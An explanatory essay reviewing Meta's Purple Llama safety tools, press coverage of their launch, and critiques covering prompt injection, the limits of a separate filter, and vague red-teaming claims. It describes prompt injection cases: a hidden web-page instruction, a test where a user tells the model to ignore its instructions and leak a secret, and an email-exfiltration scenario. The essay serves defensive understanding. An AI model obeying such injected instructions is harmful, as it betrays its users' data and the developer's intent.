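In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help society deploy AI more safely. He added that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check (quoted in Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). But he had also said on a podcast that a large enough change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly.

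Meta then released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from Meta's work on Llama. Zuckerberg promised open models would follow. In August, he called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta announced at the same time that it was opening the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg also said Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

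Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But Meta has not committed to opening every model. When it released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

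The Purple Llama tools stayed open. The repository was still public and active in June 2026, although Meta had archived its repositories for Llama 3 and Code Llama. In August, Meta's developer site still offered *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the successor to its prompt injection filter, as a free download. But Meta described the filter as support for Llama 3 and Llama 4, and did not mention the Muse models listed elsewhere on the page.

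Meta's advice to developers has also become less specific. With Llama 4, it recommended Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, according to ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*. In its description of Muse Glimmer, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta "strongly" recommends "additional guardrails" but does not name any, and the list of released files includes no safety filter. Meta says it tested the model with input and output safeguards but does not identify them. When it announced Muse Spark Open, it named no separate filter and said it had given the model extra safety training instead.

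Meta still relies on filters. Sheasha describes separate models and classifiers that inspect the inputs and outputs of the model behind the Muse agent. Meta has also begun to share more about its own testing. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it promised reports on its risk assessments, test results and remaining weaknesses, under standards that apply to both open and closed models. The reports let outsiders examine Meta's work, but developers still need tools to test or protect other products.

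Developers can use the older filters with the new models. Prompt Guard 2, for example, labels any text "benign" or "malicious", so it doesn't have to be paired with a Llama model. Developers have good reason to add protection, since prompt injection attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time in one of Meta's tests. Several free filters are available, but developers have to work out for themselves which ones suit the model.

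## Early press coverage and the main objections

Six outlets that covered Purple Llama in its first two weeks mostly repeated what Meta had written. The Decoder's *Meta's Purple Llama aims to make open-source AI safer* is a one-paragraph summary. PYMNTS's *Meta Debuts Security Tools in Llama AI Model* quotes Meta's blog post at length and dates the launch "Thursday (Dec. 6)", although that Thursday was 7 December.

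SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces Purple Llama initiative* (2023) omitted some of Meta's qualifications. Meta had called CyberSecEval "what we believe is the first" industry-wide set of such tests. SiliconANGLE described the tests as "believed to be the first", without attributing that belief to Meta. It also wrote that Meta would gradually release "all of the tools and evaluations" that AI developers need, although Meta had promised only to bring tools and evaluations together over time.

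In Malwarebytes' *Meta's Purple Llama wants to test safety risks in AI models* (2023), Pieter Arntz cited GitHub's claim that its Copilot assistant helps produce 46% of code, alongside Meta's 30% figure for insecure code, which applies only to Meta's tests. Arntz also connected the launch with new guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on moving to memory-safe programming languages. These languages prevent errors such as copying text into a space too small for it, whether a person or a model writes the code.

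VentureBeat's coverage was the most enthusiastic. A week after the launch, it wrote that Purple Llama "signals a new era" and that Meta "gets the win" for uniting competitors. It argued that executives need to see such cooperation before they trust generative AI and spend money on it. But its evidence of cooperation was Meta's list of partners, and Meta had not said what any of them would do.

Axios was the only one of the six outlets to interview someone at Meta or to mention critics. Meta's Joseph Spisak told Axios that cybersecurity risks around language models were "a pervasive problem that we need to mitigate".

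SiliconANGLE and VentureBeat both got their outside opinion from Andy Thurai, a vice president and principal analyst at Constellation Research. Thurai called Purple Llama "a very welcome addition". He said that Meta had released tools while the AI Alliance was still "only at a talking level", and that Meta's partners included large companies from outside the Alliance. He also noted that Meta would allow commercial use, and said that limits on such use had been the biggest complaint about Llama's licence. That complaint fits Meta's first LLaMA model, which was for research only, better than Llama 2, which most companies could already use for free. Thurai considered the release "a good first step" but wanted to see "a lot more", without specifying what.

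None of the six outlets reported trying either tool. The most specific criticism came from a software developer's blog.

### Did Meta neglect prompt injection?

Simon Willison wrote on 8 December that the launch had disappointed him because Meta had said almost nothing about prompt injection. He had proposed that name in September 2022, according to the website AI Engineer.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page with a pancake recipe, and the page's author has added a line telling AI assistants to end with a poem about turnips. The summary arrives with the poem, which neither the user nor the company that built the assistant wanted. This can happen because the company's instructions, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. The poem is harmless, but an assistant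 that can read private email and send messages could follow a far more damaging instruction.

Willison found one mention of prompt injection in Meta's material. The *Responsible Use Guide* described it as involving "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which he called incorrect. The description fits a jailbreak better, since the user may be the victim of a prompt injection.

Llama Guard screens for harmful subjects such as violence and drugs, so it is unlikely to flag an injected instruction to forward an invoice to a new address. It is also open to prompt injection itself, as Inan and colleagues warned, because its own instructions and the conversation it classifies are part of the same input.

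Willison added that Meta's two cybersecurity topics, insecure code and help for attackers, were not "anywhere near as important" as reducing prompt injection. He gave no argument in his short post for this ranking, which depends on how people use a model. Insecure code is a risk for any programmer who accepts a model's suggestions, while prompt injection is mainly a risk for applications that read text from strangers, especially if they can also take actions.

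He also offered Meta an excuse, guessing that its researchers, "like the rest of us", had "no idea how to fix it yet". That would explain why Meta released no defense, but it could have measured the problem without knowing how to solve it.

Meta published such measurements four months later in CyberSecEval 2, by Bhatt and colleagues, which tests models against 15 prompt injection techniques. In one test, the developer's instructions contain a secret that the model must not reveal, and the user tells the model to ignore those instructions. A second model then checks whether the answer contains the secret. The attacks succeeded 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that training alone had not solved the problem and that developers needed to design further protections into their applications. They also defined prompt injection more accurately than the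 guide had, as a problem of mixing untrusted text with a developer's trusted instructions.

The Prompt Guard filter followed in July 2024, and in October 2025 Meta published advice that doesn't depend on a filter catching every attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is for people who build agents, programs in which a model takes actions for a user. It describes prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities in one session:

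- reading text from untrustworthy sources
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

Meta illustrated the rule with an imaginary email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. The theft requires all three abilities, so the developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft. If a task needs all three abilities at once, Meta says a person should supervise the agent, or its actions should be checked in some other reliable way.

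The rule limits the damage from an attack that nobody has noticed, but it makes agents less useful. An assistant that reads only mail from close friends will miss most business mail. Meta acknowledged that users may approve a warning without reading it, that some background tasks have no good point at which to ask for approval, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information.

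Almost two years after the launch, Meta and its critic Willison largely agreed. Meta credited his "lethal trifecta" as one inspiration for the rule. The trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together let an attacker steal data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) replied that Meta had improved on his idea, because the rule's third ability includes changing things as well as sending data out. He called the rule the best practical advice available, and found it "refreshing" that another major laboratory regarded prompt injection as unsolved.

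The Muse agent, which Meta launched in September 2026, needs all three abilities to do its job. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system on the assumption that the data the agent reads may be used to attack it. Each user's Muse has its own computer in the cloud, where the agent works in an isolated compartment and has no access to the user's real passwords or other credentials. Everything it does in the outside world passes through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which it cannot override. Classifiers outside the compartment inspect the model's inputs and outputs, including for prompt injection. Meta's bug bounty pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

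These defenses go far beyond anything in the 2023 release, but hostile web content remains a problem. In November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let one malicious web page expose users' private chats.

Willison's objection has held up well. Meta had good reason to test for insecure code, but it left out prompt injection, which it later called a fundamental weakness. It could have included a test for prompt injection without knowing how to fix it.

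### A filter protects only where someone runs it

Axios wrote at the end of its launch-day report that critics found the approach of the *Responsible Use Guide* "insufficient" for managing how people can misuse an open model. The report did not name the critics or give their reasons, and the guide was older than the new tools. But a simple argument supports their view, and it applies to the tools as well.

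Llama Guard is separate from the model it protects. Someone who downloads Llama 2 has to install the filter, connect it to the model and decide what should happen when it flags a message. A person who wants the model to write scam emails can leave the filter out. Safety training is part of the model's weights, so every copy starts with it, but researchers have shown that people who have the weights can undo much of it.

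The reply is that Meta made the tools for developers acting in good faith. The company's stated aim was to help developers "responsibly deploy" generative AI, and even responsible developers have to deal with hostile users. If a school uses Llama Guard to filter a homework chatbot, a pupil who asks how to make a weapon can't switch the filter off, because it runs on the school's server. But a pupil who downloads the model and runs it at home has no filter unless they install one.

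Some of the claims made at the launch were too broad. In a passage that PYMNTS quoted, Meta said it believed the tools would "reduce the helpfulness of LLMs to cyber adversaries". SiliconANGLE wrote that they would help prevent hackers from using language models in attacks. The tools can do this when a hacker uses a product whose developer has used them to filter or improve the model, but they cannot stop a hacker who runs an unfiltered copy.

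CyberSecEval can have a wider effect than Llama Guard if a model's developer uses it before release. Bhatt and colleagues say one purpose of the second edition is to let developers test a model, train it to refuse more of the dangerous requests and test it again. Every copy of the model then starts with the improvement, although a determined person may still be able to remove it.

Llama Guard is an open-weight model too, and someone could use it as a chatbot instead of a filter. Inan and colleagues warned that it might then produce unethical or unsafe text, since they had not trained it to chat safely. The outside contractors they hired to attack it found no risks beyond those of Llama 2, the model it was based on. Anyone could already download Llama 2, so releasing the filter probably added little danger.

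By 2026 the industry was dividing responsibility for agents more explicitly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives separate tasks to developers and deployers. Developers, who make the models, should anticipate likely uses and help others build safeguards, and they have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection. Deployers, who put the models to use, can apply established security controls to the systems the agent runs on. With an open-weight model, this division works only if the deployer is willing to do its part.

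The critics' objection is therefore no reason to withhold the tools, which can help careful developers without leaving anyone else worse off. But free filters do little to address the concern about what careless or malicious people will do with a downloaded model.

### Is "red teaming" too vague to show that a model is safe?

When Meta adopted the purple label, companies and governments were promoting red teaming as a safety measure but did not agree on what it involved. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises. Five tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and one took place at the hacker conference DEF CON.

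The exercises had little in common. Some organisations tested once, while others used each round to decide what to examine next. Some looked for a particular danger, such as a risk to national security, but more had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Even when the aim was broad, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. In half of the cases, the organisations published no specific examples of the failures they found, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

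Feffer and colleagues also called the definition of red teaming in Biden's executive order "strikingly vague". The order did not specify which risks a red team should look for, who should take part, how they should report their findings or whether red teaming was enough by itself. The researchers accepted that companies might use the method well in private, but objected that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They could examine only what companies had disclosed, so some exercises may have been more thorough than they appeared.

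The complaint applies to part of the Llama Guard paper. Inan and colleagues report the result of the contractors' red teaming in one sentence but do not say how many people took part, how long they worked or what they tried, so a reader cannot judge how thoroughly the contractors looked for problems.

This objection applies much less to CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions that organisers should answer about any red-teaming exercise, and CyberSecEval answers several of them. It tests for specific threats, namely insecure code and help with ten categories of attack. It has a stated measure of success, and anyone can repeat the tests because Meta published the code. Other questions remain open, including how much risk is acceptable and who must fix the failures. A developer whose model passes 70% of the tests for insecure code still has to decide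 whether that is good enough.

Fixed tests also can't change tactics when an attack fails, as a good red team can. Developers can even train a model on published prompts until it scores well, without making it much safer against new ones. Bhatt and colleagues' prompt injection tests leave out attacks that unfold over several messages or improve through repeated attempts. They also don't try to cover every known technique, because new ones appear so quickly that a complete list would soon be out of date.

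In research that Willison described in 2025, defenses that had stopped nearly all attacks in their makers' own tests mostly failed when the attackers could adapt. A good score on CyberSecEval is clearer evidence than a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model, but the score covers only the attacks in the test. A developer still needs people to attack the model to learn how well it resists someone who keeps trying.
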